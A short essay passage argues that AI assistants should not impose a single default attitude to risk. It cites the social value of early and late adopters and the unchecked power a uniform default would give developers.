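A society also benefits when its members have different attitudes to risk, because those who wait to try a new product can learn from what happens to those who try it early. If an assistant persuaded everyone to wait, there would be no evidence from ordinary use, but if it persuaded everyone to try the product early, a problem like the one with the dengue vaccine in the Philippines could reach the whole population before anybody noticed it.

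Finally, a single default attitude to risk gives its developer power that is hard to check. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, but the public may have little control over AI systems and may not know why those systems made the choices they did. Letting users choose from a range of disclosed attitudes would give them some control, but many people never change a default setting. Asking users about their attitude when a decision depends on it would probably preserve more variety.
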